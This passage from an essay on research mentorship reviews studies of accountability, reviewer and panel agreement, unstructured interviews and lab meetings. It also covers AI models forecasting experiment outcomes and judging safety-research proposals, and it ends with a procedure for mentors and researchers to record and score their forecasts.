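People in the jam and quiz experiments were asked for reasons but had little cause to worry about what anyone would think of them. Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's beliefs or actions to others. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* takes this definition from a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock.

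Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think more self-critically under particular conditions. People have to know before they form an opinion that they will have to justify it, because those who have already committed themselves tend to look for more reasons why they were right. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their conclusion. Its views should be unknown, because people who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards that view.

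A supervisor who suggests a project and asks the researcher a month later to justify it breaks two of these conditions. The researcher knows which answer the supervisor would like and has already worked on the project for a month. The supervisor would do better to tell the researcher on Monday that they will have to compare three possible projects on Friday, without saying which one the supervisor prefers.

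Calibration did not improve when Koriat and colleagues had another 44 volunteers write a reason for each possible answer before choosing one. The volunteers may have already picked an answer when they read the question. A researcher can settle on a project just as early, so the mentor should ask about reasons while the researcher is still looking for ideas.

Giving reasons may do little to make a judgment more accurate. In the experiments reported in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, people had to justify some of their judgments, chosen at random. They became less confident in those judgments but no more accurate.

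### When an AI model fills in the form

Researchers can have an AI model make the same forecast with and without an explanation. Ning and colleagues did this using a "prediction card", a six-field form covering their checklist of predictions, including a result that would refute the claim.

Ning and colleagues had a model propose changes to small machine-learning systems. None of its 60 ordinary proposals covered all six fields of a card, but 59 of 60 did when they asked it to fill in the card. The directions it predicted were right 59.6% of the time in the ordinary proposals and 57.6% on the cards. With so few proposals, the true difference could be nearly 20 points in either direction, so the study doesn't prove that the cards were useless. But a complete form, even one that includes a result that would refute the hypothesis, mostly shows a mentor that the researcher was asked for those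 details.

The ranges on the cards were also too narrow. The model was supposed to give ranges with an 80% chance of containing the result, but only 56% of them did.

Another study tested whether an explanation helps its reader. The model DeepSeek V4 Pro forecast the results of 72 experiments on Tox21, a dataset of chemicals' effects in laboratory tests. The outcome was a change in a score that runs from 0 to 1. The model made each forecast twice, in separate sessions, under three conditions: with only a description of the experiment, with that experiment's card as well, or with the card for a sister experiment that made the same change under a different random seed.

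| What the forecaster saw | Average gap between its two forecasts | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.0100 | 0.0206 |
| Description and the experiment's own card | 0.0036 | 0.0204 |
| Description and the sister experiment's card | 0.0041 | 0.0202 |

The cards made the forecasts agree much more closely, but without a confirmed gain in accuracy. When Ning and colleagues repeated the test with another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, the gap shrank by a similar proportion and the error rose from 0.0182 to 0.0202. Two forecasts that start from the same number on a card will be close even if that number is wrong. A mentor should therefore be cautious about taking reassurance from similar estimates by two colleagues who read the same persuasive plan.

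One pair of cards shows how easily a model can produce a reason. In both experiments, a program took in more of the structure around each atom in a molecule. On one card, the model predicted that the score would fall by 0.010 because different structures would end up with the same code. On the other, it predicted a rise of 0.012 because the program could recognise larger ring structures. The score fell in both experiments, by 0.020 and 0.010.

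The forecasting model may have been unable to use explanations. To check, Ning and colleagues wrote explanations themselves for 40 simulated tasks. The planned change was to add squared terms to a model, which helps a lot if the underlying relationship is curved and hurts slightly if it is straight. The ordinary description didn't indicate which it was.

| What the forecaster saw | Average error, in percentage points |
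|---|---|
| Description only | 6.4 |
| Description and a true note about the relationship | 3.8 |
| Description and a false note | 8.2 |

So the model could use a reason that was true and gave it new information. The true note made its repeated forecasts more accurate but also made them agree less, so agreement was a poor guide to accuracy here too.

In the running example, the mentor could have thought of "honesty should carry over to new subjects" on their own. The note "In the early runs, the model still answered 98% of the familiar questions" is useful if it is true. Since a false note was worse than no note, the mentor should check the 98% figure against the logs before relying on it.

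### Learning from results or from arguments

Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to pick the better of two research ideas, using past pairs labelled only with the winner. Its score rose from 51.4% to 77.0%.

They also tried training it to reason in writing before answering. The model wrote several arguments about each past pair, and Wen and colleagues discarded those that ended in the wrong answer. Training on the remaining arguments gave 48.0% if they picked among them at random, and 47.8% if a language model did the picking. (Because their scoring penalises inconsistent answers, these figures are not really below chance.)

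Wen and colleagues suspect that the arguments were often unsound, because GPT-4.1 was close to guessing. If a model guesses between two ideas, about half its arguments reach the right answer, and discarding the rest doesn't remove bad arguments that were right by chance. A researcher who studies only stories about successful projects can have the same problem, because the reasons people give may have had nothing to do with the success.

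Written reasoning may still be useful for learning to predict research. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a model that forecasts well would presumably write better arguments to learn from. But this result is a good reason for a laboratory to record the outcomes of all its experiments, including the dull ones, even if nobody has time to explain each one.

### How far this carries over to researchers

None of these experiments tested researchers forecasting their own work. The students in the quiz had no stake in the question about the Sabines, and they could find contrary reasons by searching their memory for a few minutes. A researcher may have spent months on a plan, and the objection that matters may be one nobody has thought of yet. The lawyers are a closer match because they had a stake in a real case that would take months to resolve. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues think lawyers may also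 be overconfident because they need to seem confident to clients, and researchers who depend on grants have a similar need.

The results on models apply better to some parts of a mentor's job than to others. DeepSeek reading a card from another session is roughly like a mentor reading a written plan, so it is reasonable to worry that mentors also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. But unlike a researcher, a model has no reputation to protect and hasn't spent a year on the project, so its forecasts can't show whether a question asked too late would make a researcher more resistant to changing the plan.

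A laboratory could test this directly by tossing a coin before each experiment to decide whether the researcher must first write a contrary reason. It would need roughly 900 yes-or-no forecasts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in overconfidence of about six points, the size found in the first quiz experiment. Asking for a contrary reason takes only a minute or two, so a mentor needn't wait for that study, but a researcher who has given one may still be poorly calibrated.

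## What discussion with a mentor or reviewer adds

A researcher working alone can raise only the objections that their own knowledge suggests. A mentor may have watched a similar training run fail, or may notice that the researcher has misread a paper. But two people who talk at length often end up agreeing even if neither has learned anything, so their agreement is poor evidence that the conversation helped. A better check is whether their views have moved closer to those of someone who didn't take part.

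### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

TASTE tests how well AI models judge proposals for safety experiments. Baig and colleagues, who built it, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience judged them, with four researchers assigned to each set of three. The researchers first worked alone, scoring each proposal from 1 to 5 and rating their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored the proposals again.

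Whenever a researcher preferred one proposal to another for the same question, Baig and colleagues checked whether the researchers in the other pair had the same preference. Guessing would produce agreement 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

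Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose from 53% to 68% after discussion. The first figure covers all judgments and the second only strong ones, so the rise combines the effect of discussion with the effect of excluding people who weren't sure. Agreement rose from 59% to 68% among strong judgments but fell from 53% to 49% across all judgments.

Even the nine-point rise could be chance. It rests on 70 comparisons before discussion and 58 after, and if these were all independent, the 95% interval for the change would run from about −8 to +26 points. One researcher, who supplied 30 of the 58, agreed with the other pair 62% of the time, hardly more than the 59% for all preferences formed alone.

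Baig and colleagues also tested whether averaging partners' scores could replace discussion. They averaged each strong-confidence score from before the discussion with the partner's score, and agreement was 57%, no better than without averaging. They take this as a sign that people learn something from talking that their separate scores don't contain. That is plausible, but the averages gave only 44 comparisons, so the gap between 57% and 68% is uncertain too.

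Perhaps the researchers learned which of their judgments to trust. A researcher who is still confident after hearing a good objection may have better grounds for confidence than one who hasn't heard it. The study didn't test this, but a mentor can easily ask "How confident are you now?" at the end of a meeting and give little weight to a weakly held preference.

The schedule also allowed only about six minutes alone with each proposal and four minutes of discussion, so a mentor who spends an hour on one plan might achieve more.

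### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues transcribed the conversations and used the model Claude Fable 5 to identify the main cause of each of 129 disagreements. The last column below lists what might settle each kind of disagreement.

| Main cause | Share | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% | Earlier results or a cheap test |
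| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Possibly nothing, but both people can state their weights |
| One person misread the proposal | 17% | Reading it again |
| One person didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Naming the work |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Rewriting it |
| Unclear how well a proposal had to answer the question | 5% | Agreeing on the criterion |
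| Other | 19% | |

Misreadings, earlier work that someone didn't know about, and confusing text account for about a third of the disagreements, and a few minutes of talk can often clear these up. So it makes sense for the mentor to start a meeting by restating the plan in their own words. If the mentor thinks the 5,000 examples teach the model to refuse whole topics, the researcher can correct that before they discuss whether H (honesty about ignorance) is likely.

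Two people can have a good discussion and still disagree about how much each consideration matters. In one case, a researcher liked a proposal because it was a simple first step, while their partner thought it lacked novelty. Neither changed their rankings after talking, but each now understood why the other disagreed. A mentor and a researcher who reach this point should probably stop debating and decide who will make the choice.

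### Agreement is not correctness

Nobody carried out the 135 proposals, so the study can't show which researchers were right. Suppose two people each pick the better of two proposals with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

a² + (1 − a)².

If a is 0.8, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%, so the 68% in the study could mean that each researcher was right 80% of the time. It could also mean that each was right only 20% of the time, because a value of 0.2 gives the same result. And if both researchers favour whatever resembles the work of a famous laboratory, they could agree 90% of the time and be right only half the time.

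The researchers in the study may have shared a bias. They tended to prefer proposals that AI models rated as more novel and less tractable. This is reasonable if novel projects are more valuable, and their instructions were not to worry much about whether a project would fit the time available. But people who won't have to do the work may also underestimate how much its difficulty matters.

### An AI model as a second reader

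For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence after discussion. They estimate that other researchers agree with these preferences 77% of the time. These pairs were unusually clear cases, so agreement would be lower for typical proposals.

Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others did no better than guessing, within the margin of error. At its lowest reasoning effort, Fable 5 scored only 48%. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the research question, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

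These results date from August 2026 and don't include Claude Opus 5.5, which beat human experts at designing experiments in TasteVal. For now, a mentor has more reason to ask a model whether an error rate will fall than whether a project is worth doing.

Baig and colleagues also ran a small blind trial. In December 2025, they generated 40 proposals with an AI model, chose the best two, lightly edited their style, and entered them in a real selection round for Anthropic's fellowship. The reviewers didn't notice that a model had written them. One ranked last and the other 37th out of 74.

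A single middling rank is weak evidence of a model's ability when experienced reviewers agree so poorly. Baig and colleagues think the trial's result partly reflects the limits of reviewers who have at most 30 minutes, and partly shows that models can write good proposals. Either way, a competent written plan is no longer much evidence that the researcher worked it out themselves, so a mentor has another reason to discuss it in person.

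### Reviewers' scores before and after the work

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested reviewers' judgments of research ideas by recruiting 43 researchers to carry the ideas out. The researchers each spent an average of 103 hours on a randomly assigned idea in natural language processing, written by either a human expert or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers in an earlier study had already scored the ideas. Different reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

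| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before the projects were carried out, reviewers preferred the AI ideas on every measure. Afterwards they preferred the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The model is now very old, so the comparison doesn't show how good AI ideas are today.

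The results for the reviewers are more relevant to a mentor. In most cases, an idea's score before the work correlated only weakly with its score afterwards. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative. Some of this is noise, because different people gave the two scores and reviewers disagree even about the same document. But noise wouldn't explain why scores for AI ideas fell so much more than scores for human ones.

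Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to see what had changed. Before the experiments were run, reviewers often assumed the method would succeed. One called the outcome "pretty hard to predict" and then wrote that, if the experiments worked, any conference should accept the paper. This reviewer had judged what the plan would contribute if it succeeded, but not whether it would succeed.

Reviewers also almost entirely overlooked missing comparisons with simpler methods, high computing costs and poor generality until they had experiments to read. For six of the AI ideas, the researchers replaced the planned human raters with automatic scoring to save time and money. The planned human study had been a major reason for at least one idea's high early scores. Leaving out these six ideas didn't change the overall result.

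A mentor could find many of these faults before the work begins by asking which simple method the researcher will compare with, what resources a full run needs, and what the researcher will cut if time runs short.

### Panels that settle on their own standard

Adding people to a discussion doesn't necessarily bring it closer to an outside view. For *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 scientists for four panels modelled on those of the US National Institutes of Health. The panels drew on the same pool of 25 cancer-research applications. In each panel, three reviewers scored each application in advance, and the panel then discussed the better-scoring half.

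Pier and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Scores | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

Discussion made reviewers on the same panel agree more, but it widened the differences between panels. For example, three panels initially gave one application average scores of 3.0, 2.3 and 2.3, on a scale where 1 is best and 9 is worst. After discussion, their scores were 5.0, 2.6 and 2.1.

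Part of the reason may be that each panel worked out for itself what the numbers meant. In one exchange, a panel member told a reviewer that an "average" application sounded more like a five than the four he had given it. The reviewer listed its strengths and agreed that he was using the four to encourage the applicants. His panel then knew what he meant by a four, but the other panels didn't. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports a correlation of 0.94 between the time a panel spent on such talk and how far its scores converged, though with only four panels this evidence is only suggestive.

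Panels can also reach different judgments from the same reviews. In *Exploring the potential role of community engagement*, a study of clinical research funding, two panels received identical scores and comments for four proposals but described the strengths and weaknesses differently and reached different scores. One panel included community members as well as scientists, which may explain some of the difference.

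Reviewers don't always disagree this much. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which covers a large European fellowship scheme, found high agreement both before and after reviewers met. Discussion may also change fewer funding decisions than scores. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* reports that, by some estimates, discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line.

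Choosing reviewers more carefully may not reduce disagreement much either. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They examined factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, and most associations with disagreement were small.

It is harder to establish whether panels pick the right projects. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) examined 102,740 funded grants and found that the panels' scores were poor at distinguishing more productive grants from less productive ones. But all these grants had scored in the top fifth, so panels might still be able to tell a good application from a bad one.

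A mentor and a researcher who have worked together for two years resemble these panels in some ways. They may agree that a plan is "promising" because they have come to use the word in the same way. To check, they can send the plan to someone in another group and ask for a forecast before sharing their own opinions.

### Feeling informed

After a lively conversation with a researcher, a mentor will probably feel that they learned a lot about whether the project will work. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) tested how far people can trust such a feeling. In the study, 76 students each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's grades for one semester. The interviewers also saw the student's earlier grades.

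In one group, the interviewee secretly answered the second half of the questions almost at random. The interviewee said yes if the first letters of a question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. No interview broke down. On a four-point scale, interviewers in this group rated the value of the information at 3.3, compared with 3.0 for those who asked the same kind of question and got truthful answers. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that random answers left interviewers feeling less informed.

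The interviews also made predictions worse. The students' predictions correlated 0.31 with the real grades when they had interviewed the person and 0.61 when they hadn't. Earlier grades alone correlated 0.65. Dana and colleagues suggest that irrelevant details distracted the students from the one useful fact, the person's earlier grades.

In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews, and this neither helped nor harmed their predictions. Afterwards, the experimenters told them that half the recordings contained random answers. Of the 32 who had seen such a recording, 19 still thought the answers were truthful.

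People can find a coherent story in almost anything. Dana and colleagues describe a job candidate who impressed a panel by staying calm after arriving 25 minutes late. She had the wrong starting time and thought she was early, but nobody on the panel asked a question that would have revealed this.

Unlike the interviewers, mentors usually know the subject they are asking about and want to improve the plan, and few of them have evidence as predictive as earlier grades. But a mentor who has strong evidence, such as the result of a trial or a scored record of forecasts, should be careful not to let an impressive conversation outweigh it. Dana and colleagues recommend against using unstructured interviews for selection. They note that structured interviews predict job performance somewhat better, which is a reason to ask every researcher the same questions.

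### What laboratory meetings produce

Discussion can also give researchers ideas they didn't have. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories to see where new ideas came from. In *How scientists think*, he reports that the weekly laboratory meeting was one of the main sources. He interviewed scientists before a meeting about their hypotheses, data and next steps, recorded the meeting, and interviewed them again afterwards.

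At these meetings, colleagues asked questions and proposed other experiments and interpretations, which often forced the presenter to rethink the work. Dunbar recorded one discovery as it happened during a meeting. The scientists also used 99 analogies in 16 meetings. In one meeting, a scientist used an analogy from outside biology to point out that a finding could be due to chance.

According to Trickett, Trafton and Schunn, Dunbar also found that scientists discard hypotheses that conflict with the evidence and pay considerable attention to anomalies. They caution that Dunbar studied fairly large groups, so individuals or pairs may behave differently. Dunbar also chose famous laboratories and didn't compare them with laboratories that hold no such meetings, so the study can't show that meetings caused the laboratories' success, though the recordings do show colleagues changing a presenter's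 ideas.

In the running example, a colleague who looks at the training data might point out how many of the 5,000 examples mention recent dates, which scoring H against R (general caution) would not have revealed. Such observations are perhaps the best reason to hold a meeting, and the meeting works better if the researcher brings examples and logs instead of a summary.

Dunbar found that scientists often couldn't remember the steps by which an idea had developed. Somebody should therefore take notes during the discussion. Without them, the researcher may believe six months later that they had already suspected a problem that someone else pointed out.

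### How to run the conversation

These findings support a simple procedure. Before the meeting, the researcher writes down a forecast, a stopping threshold, the cheapest test they can think of, and who would use the result. The mentor reads the plan and privately writes down their own forecast before commenting, since research on accountability suggests that people shift towards an audience's view once they know it.

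When they meet, the mentor restates the plan and the researcher corrects any misreading. They then show each other their forecasts. Comparing the assumptions behind the forecasts is also useful, because these can differ even if the forecasts match. This can happen with Test 1, which checks whether the trained model still answers the questions it can get right.

| | Researcher | Mentor |
|---|---|---|
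| Chance that H is true | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of a pass if H is true | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of a pass if R is true | 20% | 40% |
| Overall chance of a pass | 56% | 56% |
| Probability of H after a pass | 86% | 57% |
| Probability of H after a fail | 27% | 18% |

Both put the probability of a pass at 56%, so they might think they agree. But after a pass, the researcher would be fairly confident in H, while the mentor would think it only a little more likely than not, and they would end up arguing about what the result shows after four weeks of work.

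They can deal with part of it beforehand by finding out how often a merely cautious model passes Test 1. The researcher could spend a day giving the untrained model 20 differently worded instructions to be cautious and counting how many of the resulting versions pass. The researcher's figure implies about four, and the mentor's about eight. If the 20 versions were independent, four passes would favour the researcher's figure by about six to one, and eight would favour the mentor's by about eight to one. Instructions aren't the same as training, so the result wouldn't fully settle the matter, but it would give them better evidence to discuss than their impressions.

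Next, the researcher and mentor each give a reason their own forecast might be wrong. The mentor should do this too, since a mentor who only criticizes the researcher's forecast never has to examine their own. Both then privately write a second forecast and say how confident they are in it.

If the researcher and mentor still disagree and neither has the better forecasting record, they can average their forecasts. For any yes-or-no event, the Brier score of the average forecast is never worse than the average of the two Brier scores, where lower is better. If the forecasts are 60% and 40% and the event happens, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36, which average 0.26. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25. The gain is small here, but it grows with the square of the difference between the forecasts.

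When the result comes in, they score all four forecasts. Over time, the scores show whether the second forecasts are better than the first, which is the most direct evidence of whether their conversations help. The scores also show whether the mentor is usually right when they disagree. If the mentor is right in 70% of disagreements in the long run, there is about a 61% chance that the mentor will be right in at least 14 out of 20, compared with 6% for someone guessing. A mentor with several researchers could collect 20 disagreements in a year or two, particularly if they also forecast small things.

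This procedure would be excessive for an afternoon's experiment, but for a three-month plan it adds perhaps half an hour to a meeting that should happen anyway.

### Learning from a mentor who may be wrong

Between such meetings, researchers can practise on ideas they will never have time to test. Olah recommends listing research ideas, having a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discussing the ones they still disagree about after some reflection. Neel Nanda advises researchers to predict the mentor's answer and reasoning before asking a question. If they predict wrongly, they should find out what the mentor knew or noticed that they didn't. Nanda also strongly recommends paraphrasing the mentor's reasoning back to them and asking what is missing.

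Another of Olah's exercises is to watch what happens when other people try an idea the researcher has had. This can partly check the mentor's judgment. If the mentor gave the idea a 3 and another group makes it work, that is evidence against the rating. Someone with a hundred rated ideas may get several such results a year without running any experiments. However, people seldom publish failed attempts, so the published results will make low ratings look less accurate than they were.

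Christian Szegedy reports that most of his research errors came from heeding respected mentors' criticism, but he doesn't report how often he followed their advice. Without that, we can't tell whether following it made errors more likely. Suppose a researcher follows mentors in 80 decisions out of 100 and is wrong in a quarter of them, and goes against them in the other 20 and is wrong in half. Then 20 of the 30 errors came from following mentors, even though following them halved the error rate.

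Szegedy may still be right about his own case. He argues that a research idea has to be either ahead of other people's or contrary to conventional wisdom, and that the second takes less skill but more courage. A mentor is likely to hold the conventional view, and so may reject the ideas that would have stood out. Olah warned about survivorship bias in reply, and added that people differ in scientific maturity, so many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own research agenda from the start, while others would thrive.

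Sergey Gorbunov, whom Olah also quotes, tells students not to listen to their advisers at all, partly because established researchers have their own agendas. He adds that students can use this advice to reject the advice itself. A student can keep an adviser's agenda in mind without ignoring the adviser. If a mentor says that the program for counting refusals has a bug, the student should check it, whatever the mentor's agenda. If the mentor says that honesty training is a dull topic, the student could ask someone from a research group with different tastes, and should find out whether the mentor has ever worked on it.
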